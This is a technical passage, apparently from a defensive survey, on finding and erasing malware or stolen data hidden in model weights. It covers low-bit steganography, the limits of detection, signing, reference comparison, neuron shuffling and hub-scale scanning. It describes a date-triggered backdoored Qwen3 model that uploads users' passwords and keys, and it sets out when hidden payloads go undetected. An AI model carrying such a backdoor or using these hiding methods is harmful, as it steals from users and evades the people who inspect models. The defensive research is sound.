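Both tests would probably catch many of the payloads that Gilkarov and Dubin used to test Model X-Ray. The researchers compared Model X-Ray only with their own first detectors, so it is unclear how much its neural network adds.

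In these tests, a limit of four standard deviations flags about one clean bit position in 16,000. Testing the 16 lowest bits in each tensor of an FP32 model with 291 tensors means checking 4,656 positions, so about a quarter of clean models would trigger at least one false alarm. A stricter limit solves this, but only for models whose low bits are random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. A model converted from BF16 has zeros in those bits and would fail every test even though it is clean.

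Encrypted data pass both tests in FP32, because their bits are as even as those they replace. Quantised weights are different, since neighbouring values occur at different rates. Image steganalysis has long used a version of chi-square for this situation. It groups the values into pairs that differ only in the lowest bit, such as 54 and 55, and calculates

χ² = Σ (a − b)² / (a + b),

where a and b are the counts of the two values in a pair. Overwriting the lowest bit with encrypted data makes the two counts equal apart from chance, and each pair then adds about 1 to the sum.

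In GGUF's Q8_0 format there are 128 pairs, so a matrix with a payload in every lowest bit would score about 128. In a clean 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with bell-shaped weights, the paired values 54 and 55 would each occur about 75,000 times, and their counts would differ by about 1,400, while chance alone would explain a difference of only about 390. Over all the pairs, the clean matrix would score well over 1,000, so a low score is suspicious.

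Tampering with Q8_0 weights should also leave a trace that can be found without statistics. The usual converter never writes −128, because it maps the largest weight in each block to 127 or −127. Overwriting the lowest bit of −127 with a 0 changes it to −128. A matrix of this size has 524,288 blocks, so a payload in every lowest bit would create about 131,000 values of −128. Both predictions follow from the arithmetic of the format, but they need checking against files from different converters before anyone relies on them. An attacker who knows about the −128 check can leave the largest weight in each block alone, but the payload would still even out the other pairs.

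## Whether a well-hidden payload can be detected at all

An attacker who encrypts a payload and writes it into the lowest bits of FP32 weights may leave nothing for a detector to find. The argument has three premises:

1. In a clean model, some low-order bits behave like independent flips of a fair coin, and the rest of the file gives no clue to them.
2. Without the key, nobody can tell good ciphertext (the output of an encryption method) from fair coin flips.
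3. The defender has only the file.

If all three are true, writing ciphertext over those bits replaces one set of random bits with another, and no test of the file can do better than guessing. This includes running the model on test inputs and training a neural network to recognise altered files, since both work from the same bytes. Model X-Ray's test payloads were unencrypted malware, so its high scores do not contradict the argument.

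### Cachin's definition of secure hiding

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, gave the standard measure of how well a payload is hidden, first presented in 1998. Let P_C(x) be the probability that a clean file has the contents x, and P_S(x) the same probability for an altered file. The relative entropy between them is

D = Σ P_C(x) log₂ (P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

D is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a hiding method perfectly secure if D is zero and ε-secure if D is at most ε.

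D can be zero, as an example with two low bits shows. In a clean file, the bits are 00, 01, 10 or 11, each with probability 1/4. An attacker hides the payload 10 by combining it with a random two-bit key, flipping each payload bit where the key has a 1. The keys 00, 01, 10 and 11 produce 10, 11, 00 and 01, so each result still has probability 1/4. Every term of the sum is therefore 1/4 × log₂ 1, which is 0. This method is called the one-time pad, and it works for a payload of any length if the key is random, as long as the payload and never reused.

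When D is small but positive, Cachin's bound limits how well any test can detect altered files. A test that never flags a clean file must miss at least a fraction 2^−D of altered files, which is 99.3% at D = 0.01. At the same D, a test that flags up to 1% of clean files can catch at most 2.7% of altered ones, only slightly more than the 1% it would catch by flagging files at random.

Small differences add up over many weights. If FP32 weights follow a bell curve, the highest of their 16 lowest mantissa bits is 0 in 50.07% of cases. Replacing that bit with ciphertext adds about 1.4 millionths of a bit to D for each weight. For a test that looks only at this bit and never flags a clean file, the bound gives:

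| Weights altered | D in bits | Altered files missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0014 | At least 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1.4 | At least 38% |
| 16.8 million | 24 | At least one in 14 million |

The bound no longer protects the attacker in the last row, which is a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. But to use the difference, a defender would need to know the share of zeros in the clean matrix to within a few hundredths of a percentage point.

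Cachin warns that such results depend on how accurately the model describes real data. The field's usual example is two prisoners who exchange letters that a warden reads. A one-time pad is perfectly secure if innocent letters consist of random characters, but, as Cachin writes, "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption!" Weight files come closer to meeting that condition than letters do, because people expect the lowest bits of weights to look random.

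### Regularities in real low bits

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* that statistical detection needs a characteristic property of clean files that hiding a payload disturbs. They suggest looking for one in the distribution of the weights' least significant bits. Establishing that clean files have such a property is the hardest step.

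Some files clearly have properties that a payload would disturb. A model converted from BF16 to FP32 has zeros in the low 16 bits of each weight, which would otherwise look random. Some language models use the same vocabulary table for input and output, and a file may store it twice, so a payload in only one copy would make the two differ. Tables that encode word positions may follow a formula, so a defender can recalculate every bit.

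An attacker can avoid these tensors, since the argument requires only that some bits in the file are random. A model trained in FP32 may have plenty of random bits. A BF16 model has far less room for them, and rounding probably leaves even its lowest mantissa bit biased. The premise that some bits are random is therefore weakest for BF16, the format that most current language models use.

No finite set of tests can prove that the bits are fair. Ker asks in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), "How can we ever know if a real-world stegosystem is perfect?" This uncertainty is a problem for attackers too, because once a file is public, anyone who later discovers a new regularity in clean weights can check whether the file has it.

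### Payloads that are not ciphertext

The second premise fails if the attacker does not encrypt the payload, because ordinary programs and much compressed data do not look like random bits. Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020), in *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, reject storing a secret network directly in another network's low bits for a similar reason: an inspector who learned of the method could easily defeat it.

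An attacker can solve this problem with almost no effort by encrypting the payload. But practical ciphers use short keys, so their output is not truly random. With 256-bit keys, a given payload of several megabytes can become at most 2²⁵⁶ different ciphertexts, a tiny fraction of the possible bit strings of that length. A defender with unlimited computing power could try every key.

In 2002 Hopper, Langford and von Ahn therefore defined secrecy by what a feasible computation can distinguish. They proved that steganography can be secret in this sense if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also assumes that such functions exist. The second premise is therefore safe in practice for a cipher without an exploitable weakness.

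The attacker can still make the payload detectable by adding structure after encryption, such as an unencrypted length field or a known error-correcting code. The code's redundant bits satisfy equations that random bits would satisfy only by chance.

### Evidence outside the file

A defender often has more than the weight file, such as a reference copy or the extractor, the code that recovers the payload. But the extractor can look harmless. Wood and Stringer describe one that contains only ordinary tensor operations and no malicious bytes of its own. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the extractor in the Python package that users would install anyway to get the code for the model's architecture.

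An extractor that runs on the victim's computer also needs the key, either in its own code or from somewhere it can reach. A defender who finds the extractor and the key can decrypt the payload, however random the ciphertext looks. The dishonest supplier in Song and colleagues' 2017 study avoids this risk by reading the stolen data on its own machine. The argument that a payload can be undetectable is therefore stronger for stolen data than for malware.

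### The square root law

If the disguise is imperfect, the amount of data that an attacker can hide at a fixed risk of detection grows only with the square root of the available space. Ker traces this square root law from a conjecture in 2005 to a first proof in 2006. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009), Filler, Ker and Fridrich proved it for data in which each element depends on the one before it.

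If weights follow a bell curve, the 19th mantissa bit from the bottom is 0 in 50.6% of clean weights. A ciphertext bit is 0 half the time, so an attacker who replaces this bit with ciphertext in 821,000 of seven billion weights removes about 4,900 zeros on average. Chance alone typically moves the count by about 42,000, so the payload's effect is too small to distinguish from chance variation. In a model with four times as many weights, chance variation only doubles, so the attacker can replace only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection.

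For independent bits, a derivation in the dissertation of Filler gives approximately

D = m²(p − q)² / (2p(1 − p) n ln 2),

where n is the number of weights, m the number of replaced bits, p the share of zeros in clean bits and q their share in the payload. With p = 0.506, q = 0.5 and D held at 0.01, the limits are:

| Weights | Payload | Share of the available bits |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 10 KB | 0.12% |
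| 7 billion | 103 KB | 0.012% |
| 700 billion | 1.03 MB | 0.0012% |

The choice of which bits to change can also carry information. With the best possible coding, the limit therefore grows in proportion to √n log n, still much more slowly than the file size.

*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested the law on images with three hiding methods. In the example that Filler reprints, the payload that produced a fixed detection error grew in proportion to the image's size raised to the power 0.53, close to the predicted 0.5.

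The law applies only if the clean and altered distributions differ, and in the lowest FP32 bits of model weights the difference may be negligible. If the weights follow a bell curve, an attacker could replace the four lowest bits of all seven billion weights, 3.5 gigabytes in total, and still keep D below 0.01. The 103 kilobytes in the table are therefore not a general limit for a model of that size.

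The proof also assumes that the defender knows the exact distribution of clean files. A real defender does not know whether a particular model should have 50.60% zeros or 50.59%. Because of that uncertainty of 0.01 percentage points, an attacker could replace 1.7% of the bits, or 14.6 megabytes in the seven-billion-weight model, without the count of zeros revealing it. More weights would not help a defender who only counts zeros, because the defender still would not know the exact share of zeros in the clean file.

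The type of dependence also matters. The 2009 proof allows each element to depend on its immediate predecessor, but weights in a whole row or column can share a typical size. The file's content affects the risk too. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) finds that the law cannot be applied to images without changes, because hidden data is easier to detect in a uniform picture than in a textured one.

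The proof also assumes that the hiding method changes each element independently. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016) notes that the law does not limit someone who can rewrite the whole carrier, who can hide an amount of data proportional to the carrier's size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) likewise advises taking the law "with a pinch of salt", since some theoretical models allow the hidden amount to grow linearly. The publisher of a model controls every weight, and often the training too.

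Ker reports that the law holds only if the secret key grows at least in proportion to the payload. An attacker with a short key is therefore less safe in theory, but the defender would need enough computing power to search the possible keys.

### Data in the order of neurons

PermaNet, Wood and Stringer's method, hides data in the order of neurons. It changes no values, so it does not depend on random low bits, but it does depend on their assumption that a clean model's neurons have no recognisable order.

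Even then, a defender who knows the attacker's sorting rule can find a trace, because a whole number of bits cannot use every possible order. In the earlier three-neuron example, two of the six orders were unused, and a file with either of those orders cannot contain a PermaNet payload. Wood and Stringer point out that a defender could accept only models with unused orders. This would exclude every payload but reject many clean models.

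The method is then completely insecure in Cachin's terms. D is infinite because some clean files have orders that no altered file can have. But one layer alone provides little evidence that a file was altered. In the three-neuron example, an order the method uses is only 1.5 times as likely in an altered file as in a clean one.

Checking many layers together gives much stronger evidence. In Mistral 7B, log₂(14,336!) is 177,267.99, so a payload of 177,267 bits in each layer can produce only 50.2% of that layer's possible orders. If a payload fills the model, all 32 layers have orders from that 50.2%. A clean model with random orders would pass the same test by chance about once in 3.7 billion cases. If the payload fills only eight known layers, a clean model would pass the test on those layers about once in 250 cases.

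This test fails if the sorting rule uses a secret key, because the defender can no longer tell which orders are unused. Wood and Stringer call the keyed version perfectly secure by Cachin's definition. With a short key it is, strictly speaking, only computationally secure in the sense Hopper and colleagues describe, though this makes little practical difference. The result also assumes that the orders in clean models are random, which Wood and Stringer did not test on a collection of models.

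Wood and Stringer mention one other possible test. A model may work slightly better with its neurons in their original order, because changing the order changes the rounding errors. A defender could shuffle the neurons many times and compare the results with the order in the file. If the file's order performed no better than a typical shuffle, that would suggest that someone had reordered the model. Wood and Stringer did not investigate whether the effect is large enough to measure. They conclude that a defender "cannot rely on detection" and recommend shuffling the neurons of untrusted models as a precaution.

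Guo and colleagues make a different claim of undetectability. They train one set of weights to do two tasks, a public one with the weights in their normal order and a secret one after a key rearranges them. They prove that deciding whether any rearrangement performs a given secret task well enough is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and the networks people train in practice may be easier to check.

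To test for false alarms, they took a clean network trained on CIFAR100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, and rearranged its weights to resemble a network trained on the ten-class CIFAR10. The rearranged network classified 90.6% of CIFAR10 pictures correctly, compared with 92.8% for a network deliberately trained to do both tasks. A defender who searches for a secret task by looking for a good rearrangement would therefore also find one in clean networks, unless the detection threshold fell between those two figures. Some versions of the hiding method leave a visible trace because they store a separate set of normalisation values for each task.

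### The claims that survive

A one-time-pad payload is provably undetectable from the file alone if it replaces bits that, in clean files, are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. With an ordinary cipher, the same holds for every feasible test, provided the cipher has no exploitable weakness. Neither result applies if the defender has a reference copy, or has the extractor and its key.

Weight files from models trained in FP32 plausibly contain such bits. The low bits of converted files do not qualify because they are empty, and it is doubtful that BF16 files contain any. Keyed row ordering is undetectable from the file alone if clean models have random neuron orders, but this also needs testing on real models. The failure of current detectors does not prove that real files contain such bits or that clean models have random neuron orders.

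A defender who knows the distribution of a large model's clean bits well enough can in principle detect a payload that fills them, provided that distribution is even slightly non-uniform. A much smaller payload in the same bits can remain undetectable in practice.

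## Comparing with a trusted copy and erasing what cannot be found

A defender can find a payload that no statistical test can detect by comparing the file with a clean copy of the same model, because every altered bit shows up as a difference. Without a clean copy, the defender can overwrite or rearrange the weights so that an extractor reads only noise. Both approaches work on encrypted payloads. Comparison depends on the reference copy being clean, and erasure works only if it changes the part of the file that contains the payload.

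### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If a download has the same hash as the maker's original, nobody has added anything since. A mismatch doesn't prove that someone has, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash.

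An attacker who can replace a file on a model hub can often replace the hash beside it too. To address this, the maker can digitally sign the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) maintains a signing tool for models of any format and size. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the tool first writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file in the model's folder. The signature therefore also covers any Python code and settings in that folder.

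Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an account, such as a GitHub or Google account. The service then issues a short-lived certificate that contains the account's identity, according to Sigstore's *Security model*. To verify a model, the user must enter the identity they expect, because Mir2k could have signed the trojan files with its own account and the signatures would have been valid.

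NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that the data and model sharing site Kaggle signs models at upload and checks the signatures on its servers. He hopes that loaders such as PyTorch will eventually refuse to load a model that fails the signature check. Until they do, users have to run the check themselves.

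A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they were clean when signed. The malicious add-on that Rahaman and colleagues built writes its data into the weights when training ends, so an honest owner would sign the hidden data along with the model. Signing checkpoints during training can reveal some tampering that happens before the final model is signed. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged a colleague's saved checkpoint, from which training later resumed. A signature on that checkpoint would have exposed the change.

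### Comparing tensor by tensor

If the hashes differ, the next step is to load both files without running any code, match the tensors by name and compare the weights bit by bit. The positions of the differing bits usually show what kind of change someone made:

| Change | Difference from the reference copy |
|---|---|
| Same weights in another file format | None in the weights |
| Encrypted data in the lowest 16 bits of FP32 | About half of those bits, in a stretch as long as the payload, and no higher bits |
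| One spread pattern | Every weight in the group, up or down by the same small amount |
| Reordered neurons | Almost every position, but the same rows occur elsewhere in the matrix |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights, by varying amounts that reach into the higher bits |

A 10-megabyte encrypted payload stored in the lowest 16 bits of each weight occupies five million weights and changes about 40 million bits. Only about 76 of those weights would keep their original values by chance.

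A defender can recognise a reordered model by hashing every row of a matrix and looking for the same hashes in the reference copy. PermaNet also reorders the channels, which moves the numbers within each row, so the defender should sort each row's numbers before hashing it. If every row then has a match, someone has rearranged the model without changing any values. Exact matching fails if someone has also fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning changes the values slightly. *Find the Lady* (2023) presents a method for putting neurons back in their original order and examines how well it works after such changes.

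LoRA fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, so the difference from the base model has low rank, meaning that a few rows determine all the others. A defender can check for this pattern, because encrypted bits would make the difference nearly full rank. However, rounding the merged weights to BF16 also adds full-rank noise, which can obscure the pattern. It is simpler to download only the thin matrices and merge them into a trusted copy of the base model, because the defender then has only a small file to examine.

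### How far honest fine-tuning moves the weights

A fine-tuned model always differs from its base, so a defender needs to know how much difference is normal. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far harmless and malicious versions of the same models differ from their base. The malicious behaviour comes from training, not from foreign data in the files. These models work normally until the system date reaches 2026, and then upload the user's passwords and keys while carrying out ordinary requests.

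The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two language models, on about 9,000 conversations about software. The poisoned training data contained the harmless conversations and a second copy of each with the later date and the upload command. For each tensor they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the base model,

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|,

where F(x) and G(x) are the shares of weights no larger than x in the two models. A distance of 0.0030 means that these shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points. The table gives the largest distance for any tensor:

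| Model | Harmless version | Poisoned version | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The poisoned data set was twice as large, so the poisoned models trained for 398 steps and the harmless ones for 200. To check whether longer training explained the gap, the researchers also measured the poisoned models at step 199, which gave the ratios in the last column. Most of the gap remained on the smaller model and a little over half on the larger one.

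No single threshold would work for both models, because the harmless 8B version moved four times as far as the poisoned 4B version. A defender has to train a harmless version with the supplier's recipe, which a model hub could do but most users could not. The supplier can misstate the recipe, and Pallakonda and colleagues have not tested how much that matters. They trained only one harmless version of each model, so the normal variation between training runs is unknown. A model that learned a harmless second habit might also move as far as the poisoned one.

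Anyone who repeats the measurement should sample the same positions in both models. Pallakonda and colleagues measured 100,000 weights per tensor, and two independent samples of that size from one unchanged tensor would differ by about 0.0039 on average. That is larger than the difference between the harmless 4B version and its base.

This distance works for judging training but would miss most hidden data. Encrypted data in the lowest 16 bits of FP32 weights moves each weight by less than 1%, which hardly changes the distribution, and reordering the weights doesn't change it at all. Detecting those changes requires comparing individual weights or rows.

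### When there is no reference copy

A defender can often make a reference copy of a quantised model. Many quantisation tools give the same result every time, so the defender can quantise the maker's signed original with the same tool version and settings and compare the two files. If the settings are unknown, it is easier to use the newly quantised file and discard the download. Pallakonda and colleagues point out that whoever repackages a model in a quantised format can alter it as freely as its maker could, and many people run only the repackaged version. Using the newly quantised file also avoids this risk.

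A newly trained model from an unknown supplier has no independent reference copy, and a second download from the same supplier would contain any payload that the first did. The defender can compare neighbouring layers and run the statistical tests, but a well-hidden payload passes both. The remaining option is to treat the file as if it contained a payload.

### Why overwriting leaves nothing to recover

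Suppose an extractor reads the four lowest bits of a weight, and a defender has overwritten them with 0110. The extractor gets 0110 whether the payload was 1011, 0000 or anything else. If the defender chooses every new bit without regard to the old ones, the result contains no information about the payload. In the notation of information theory,

I(P; P̂) = 0,

where P is the payload and P̂ is what the extractor reads. Error-correcting codes cannot help the attacker, because they rebuild lost bits from surviving ones and none survive. The new bits need not be random or secret. Setting them all to zero would work too.

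Researchers measure the result as bit accuracy, the share of payload bits that the extractor still reads correctly. The best result for a defender is 50%, the same as guessing. A lower figure would be worse because the attacker could flip every bit, turning 10% accuracy into 90%.

An accuracy slightly above 50% can also be enough for an attacker. If errors occur independently, an ideal code can store

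C = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a)

usable bits per payload bit at accuracy a. At 54.7% this is only 0.0063. But the 85 million weights that Foundjem and colleagues used in BERT have room for 202 megabytes at 19 bits each, so about 1.3 megabytes could still get through. The smaller of their two malware files is a tenth of that size.

### Seven methods compared

Foundjem and colleagues compared their own tool, GrayShield, with six other treatments. They hid both malware files in the lowest 19 bits of the same four transformers as in their embedding tests. GrayShield overwrites those bits with a Gray code, a sequence of numbers in which each differs from the one before by a single bit. Before treatment the extractor read the payloads almost perfectly. Afterwards the averages were:

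| Treatment | Bit accuracy | Accuracy lost by the model, in points | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrayShield | 50.3% | −0.10 | 0.05 s |
| Overwriting with a fixed pattern | 50.0% | 0.09 | 0.04 s |
| Quantisation to 8 bits and back | 50.1% | 0.07 | 0.9 s |
| Fine-tuning on 256 examples | 54.7% | 0.38 | 13.2 s |
| Random noise | 68.5% | −0.02 | 0.6 s |
| Changes to weights selected by size | 90.0% | 0.05 | 1.5 s |
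| Random bit flips | 97.3% | 0.01 | 2.6 s |

A negative loss means that the model did slightly better after treatment.

Noise fell short because it disturbs the lowest bits much more than the higher ones. The strongest noise in the test had a standard deviation of 0.0001, which is about 54,000 steps of the last FP32 bit for a weight between 1/64 and 1/32. That scrambles roughly the lowest 16 bits and leaves most of the information in the other three. The weakest noise scrambles only about nine. The average of 68.5% also includes a control run with no noise. In a second set of tests without that control, the extractor still read 62.5% of the bits correctly.

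Fine-tuning probably failed for the same reason, since it also makes small changes to the weights. Random flips were the easiest treatment to defeat. When the attacker stored every bit five times and took a majority vote, only 0.2% of the recovered bits were wrong. With GrayShield, about 50% were still wrong when the attacker used repetition, a standard error-correcting code or a different order for the payload bits.

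Foundjem and colleagues recommend GrayShield over the fixed pattern partly because its bit accuracy varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points compared with 2.6. The lower variation doesn't make GrayShield more secure, because a fixed pattern matches slightly more or less than half of a particular payload by chance, and their own proof shows that an attacker learns nothing from either method. GrayShield also disturbs the distribution of the weights about 25 times less, which may matter to anyone running statistical tests later.

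The accuracy figures come from only 512 test items per model, so the largest average loss in the table is about two answers. Foundjem and colleagues leave tests on formats shorter than FP32 to future work.

The proof covers only the bits that the defender overwrites. By default, GrayShield skips the vocabulary table and the final classifier. In BERT, these contain about 25 million weights, enough to hide 59 megabytes at 19 bits per weight, so a defender should overwrite bits there too. Payloads in higher bits survive, and patterns spread across many weights can also survive, such as the mark that Rahaman and colleagues tested.

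### Shuffling the neurons

Reordering a model's weights can destroy a payload spread across them without changing any weight's value, because the extractor then applies its secret pattern to the wrong weights. In 2025 Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested this on MaleficNet payloads of 100 to 10,240 bytes in five image networks from the ResNet family. They shuffled each layer's outputs and added a step that restored their order before the next layer. This corrupted every payload and left accuracy unchanged.

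The alternatives did much worse. Retraining corrupted the payload in only one of the five networks, where it survived 25 passes through the data but not 50. Pruning 75% of the weights corrupted the payload in the three largest networks, which then kept only 76% to 79% of their original accuracy. In the smallest network, the payload survived even pruning 95% of the weights.

The extra step made the networks 26% to 48% slower to run. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) avoids this step by rearranging the next layer's weights to match. Gilkarov and Dubin also applied the method to a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which has 1.5 billion weights by their count. It shuffled neurons and groups of attention heads but moved only about 60% of the weights, because the vocabulary tables stayed in place. The 611 million unmoved weights could hold 76 megabytes of hidden data at one bit each.

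Wood and Stringer closed this gap in 2026 by also reordering the channels that run through the whole model, which moves every weight. They compared their method with NeuPerm on TinyLlama, hiding each payload in a single matrix. The table shows how often a payload became unreadable:

| Location of the payload | NeuPerm: MaleficNet | NeuPerm: short low-bit payload | NeuPerm: long low-bit payload | Wood and Stringer: all three |
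|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary table | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Feed-forward matrix | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attention matrix | 77% | 77% | 98% | 100% |

NeuPerm removed MaleficNet from the attention matrix in only 77 of 100 trials because TinyLlama has just four groups of attention heads per layer. Seven of the 24 ways to order four groups leave at least two in place, which is enough for MaleficNet's error correction, so NeuPerm should fail about 29% of the time. Wood and Stringer use only orders in which nothing stays in its original position. To remove a PermaNet payload, the defender has to shuffle the neurons inside each layer as well as the channels. When the researchers shuffled both, they erased the image that had filled Mistral 7B.

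Rounding makes a reordered model's outputs drift slightly. Wood and Stringer measured how often altered BF16 models still chose the same most likely next token as the original:

| Change | TinyLlama | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering, worst of five trials | 98.69% | 98.61% |
| Q8_0 quantisation | 97.60% | 98.43% |
| Q6_K quantisation (about 6 bits) | 94.60% | 95.11% |
| LLM.int8() quantisation (8 bits) | 93.22% | 94.93% |

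For GPT-OSS 20B, agreement with the original model averaged 97.06% after reordering. The results were less favourable for next-token probabilities, which in the worst trial on Mistral moved almost twice as far from the original as with Q8_0. If about one choice in 70 differs, long replies will often diverge in wording. The new wording isn't necessarily worse, but Wood and Stringer measured agreement with the original model and did not test ability.

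A reordering tool also has to fit the model's architecture. Because GPT-OSS has bias terms, for example, Wood and Stringer had to shuffle whole experts and groups of attention heads as well. Before the defence can be used on a new architecture, someone has to work out which parts can move together.

An attacker who expects shuffling can design a payload that does not depend on the order of the rows. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest sorting the rows by their values before hiding and reading the data, or repeating the same data in every part that can move. Either method would leave less room for the payload or make it more fragile. Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) set out to make ownership watermarks readable after this kind of reordering. A defender can therefore combine shuffling with overwriting the low bits, since a payload that survives one may not survive the other.

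### Quantisation as erasure

Many users already erase some payloads without intending to, because they quantise models to save memory. Foundjem and colleagues found that converting to 8 bits and back reduced bit accuracy to 50.1%, which made it as effective as overwriting. Tan and colleagues got the same result for low-bit payloads in language models, and PermaNet does not survive quantisation either.

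Unlike overwriting, quantisation does not guarantee that the payload is erased, because the old bits can affect how a weight is rounded. In Q8_0, with weights of typical size, neighbouring levels are about 0.0003 apart. For a weight between 1/64 and 1/32, changing the 19th-lowest bit moves it by 0.0005, enough to change the stored level. Changing the 16th-lowest bit moves it by only 0.00006 and usually has no effect. Some information from the highest payload bits can therefore remain, even if the original extractor can no longer read it.

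The evidence conflicts on whether quantisation destroys spread payloads. Gilkarov and Dubin cite earlier work in which it appeared to defeat MaleficNet, but Tan and colleagues recovered every MaleficNet payload after 4-bit quantisation. Those payloads were strong enough to ruin the models' performance, and a payload weak enough to leave a model usable might not have survived. Until someone tests weaker payloads, a defender should not rely on quantisation alone against spread payloads.

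### What erasure costs

Every form of erasure changes the file and so breaks the maker's signature. The defender should check the signature first, then sanitise the model and sign the result with their own key. A separate signed statement can record which original the new file came from. Each statement currently needs its own file, and Maruseac says a model with a long history could accumulate dozens. OpenSSF plans to combine them in the next major version of its format.

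If the defender records the random seed used for shuffling, an auditor can repeat the process and confirm that nothing else changed. The seed has to stay secret, because an extractor could use it to undo the shuffle. The values used for overwriting can be public, because overwriting destroys the old bits.

Erasure also destroys evidence, because once the low bits have been overwritten, nobody can tell from the new file whether it once held malware or stolen data, or whose it was. The defender therefore has to run statistical tests and comparisons first, and should keep the original file and its hash in isolated storage. Erasure may remove legitimate ownership marks along with a payload.

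Sanitisation also preserves any malicious behaviour the model has learned. A reordered copy of one of the poisoned Qwen3 models from 2026 would still upload the user's passwords and keys, because reordering changes the model's behaviour only through rounding. Pallakonda and colleagues caught all of the poisoned model's uploads by checking each command before it ran, with false alarms on 1.73% of legitimate commands. They tested only one malicious command, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check would recognise others.

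## False alarms and scanning at the scale of a model hub

A test that works well on one suspect file can be useless on a hub with hundreds of thousands of models. Almost all of those models are clean, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real finds. This affects signature matching, the oldest method in malware detection, as well as newer statistical detectors.

### Chance matches in random bytes and in weights

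A signature is a fixed sequence of bytes that identifies a kind of file or a known piece of malware. Windows programs begin with the two bytes 4D 5A, which spell MZ, and Linux programs begin with the four bytes 7F 45 4C 46. Many scanners use YARA rules, which combine such patterns with conditions such as the file's size or the position of the match. ThreatRoundup lists four YARA rules that Düzgün published for the attacks found in November.

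An ordinary program file begins with its marker. A program hidden in a model can start anywhere, so the scanner has to test every position. A pattern of k bytes matches random data at any one position with probability 1/256ᵏ. One GiB of random data has about 2³⁰ positions, so it contains about 2³⁰/2¹⁶ = 16,384 chance matches for MZ, the two-byte Windows marker. The four-byte Linux marker appears on average once per 4 GiB. If the 2.56 petabytes of GGUF repositories on Hugging Face were random data, they would contain about 600,000 Linux markers and 39 billion Windows ones.

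Weights are not random bytes, and the counts depend on the number format. These estimates assume weights that follow a bell curve:

| Data | MZ per GiB | Linux marker |
|---|---|---|
| Random bytes | 16,384 | One per 4 GiB |
| FP32 | About 8,000 | Practically none |
| BF16 | Practically none | Practically none |
| Q8_0 | About 5,000 | One per 2 to 3 GiB |

MZ can appear in BF16 only if the byte holding the sign and most of the exponent is 4D or 5A, which would make the weight larger than 100 million. The Linux marker is more common in Q8_0 than in random data because its first byte, 7F, is the value 127, which the converter gives to the largest weight in about half of all blocks. Most GGUF files hold quantised weights, so 600,000 is probably the right order of magnitude for the whole collection. An MZ is therefore worth investigating in a BF16 tensor but is not evidence of an executable in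 a quantised one.

### Checking the structure behind the marker

A scanner can remove nearly all chance matches by reading a little further. A Windows program stores, 60 bytes from its start, the position of another header, which begins with the letters PE and two zero bytes. Random data pass this check once in 4.3 billion times, which reduces the 39 billion matches to about nine. That header normally lies within the first 4,096 bytes of the program. If the scanner requires this too, the expected number of chance matches in all 2.56 petabytes falls to about 0.00001. For Linux programs, the three bytes after the marker have only four common combinations out of 16.8 million possible ones, so checking them reduces the expected number of chance matches from 600,000 to 0.14.

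Promptfoo's open-source scanner, ModelAudit, uses a related check. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, it searches raw PyTorch weight files for Windows programs and confirms each match by looking for the DOS stub, a small program that usually prints a message saying the file cannot run in DOS. Random bytes are very unlikely to contain that message, but an attacker can delete it because Windows ignores it.

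Structural checks make false alarms rare, but they don't help find a disguised payload. If an attacker combines every byte with the same one-byte key, both headers disappear. A scanner can try all 255 keys, which raises the expected number of chance matches only to about 0.002. With a four-byte key, trying every possibility would produce about 37,000 chance matches, and proper encryption rules out the search. Compression also removes the markers, as it did in one of the Mir2k files. A new signature could match the compressed bytes, but it would find only exact copies of a known payload.

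### Five malicious repositories among 226,310

Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found five malicious repositories among 226,310 with GGUF files. If b is the share of repositories that are malicious, d the share of those that a test catches, and f its false alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

The table assumes a test that catches all five:

| False alarm rate | Clean repositories flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
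|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,263 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 226 | 2% |
| 0.02% | 45 | 10% |
| 0.0022% | 5 | 50% |

If each alert takes half an hour to review, a 1% false alarm rate would mean more than 1,100 hours of work to find five repositories. A rate of about 0.02%, or one clean repository in 5,000, would reduce that to about 25 hours, which a hub could manage. Blocking files automatically would require a much lower rate, because each false alarm would take an honest developer's model offline.

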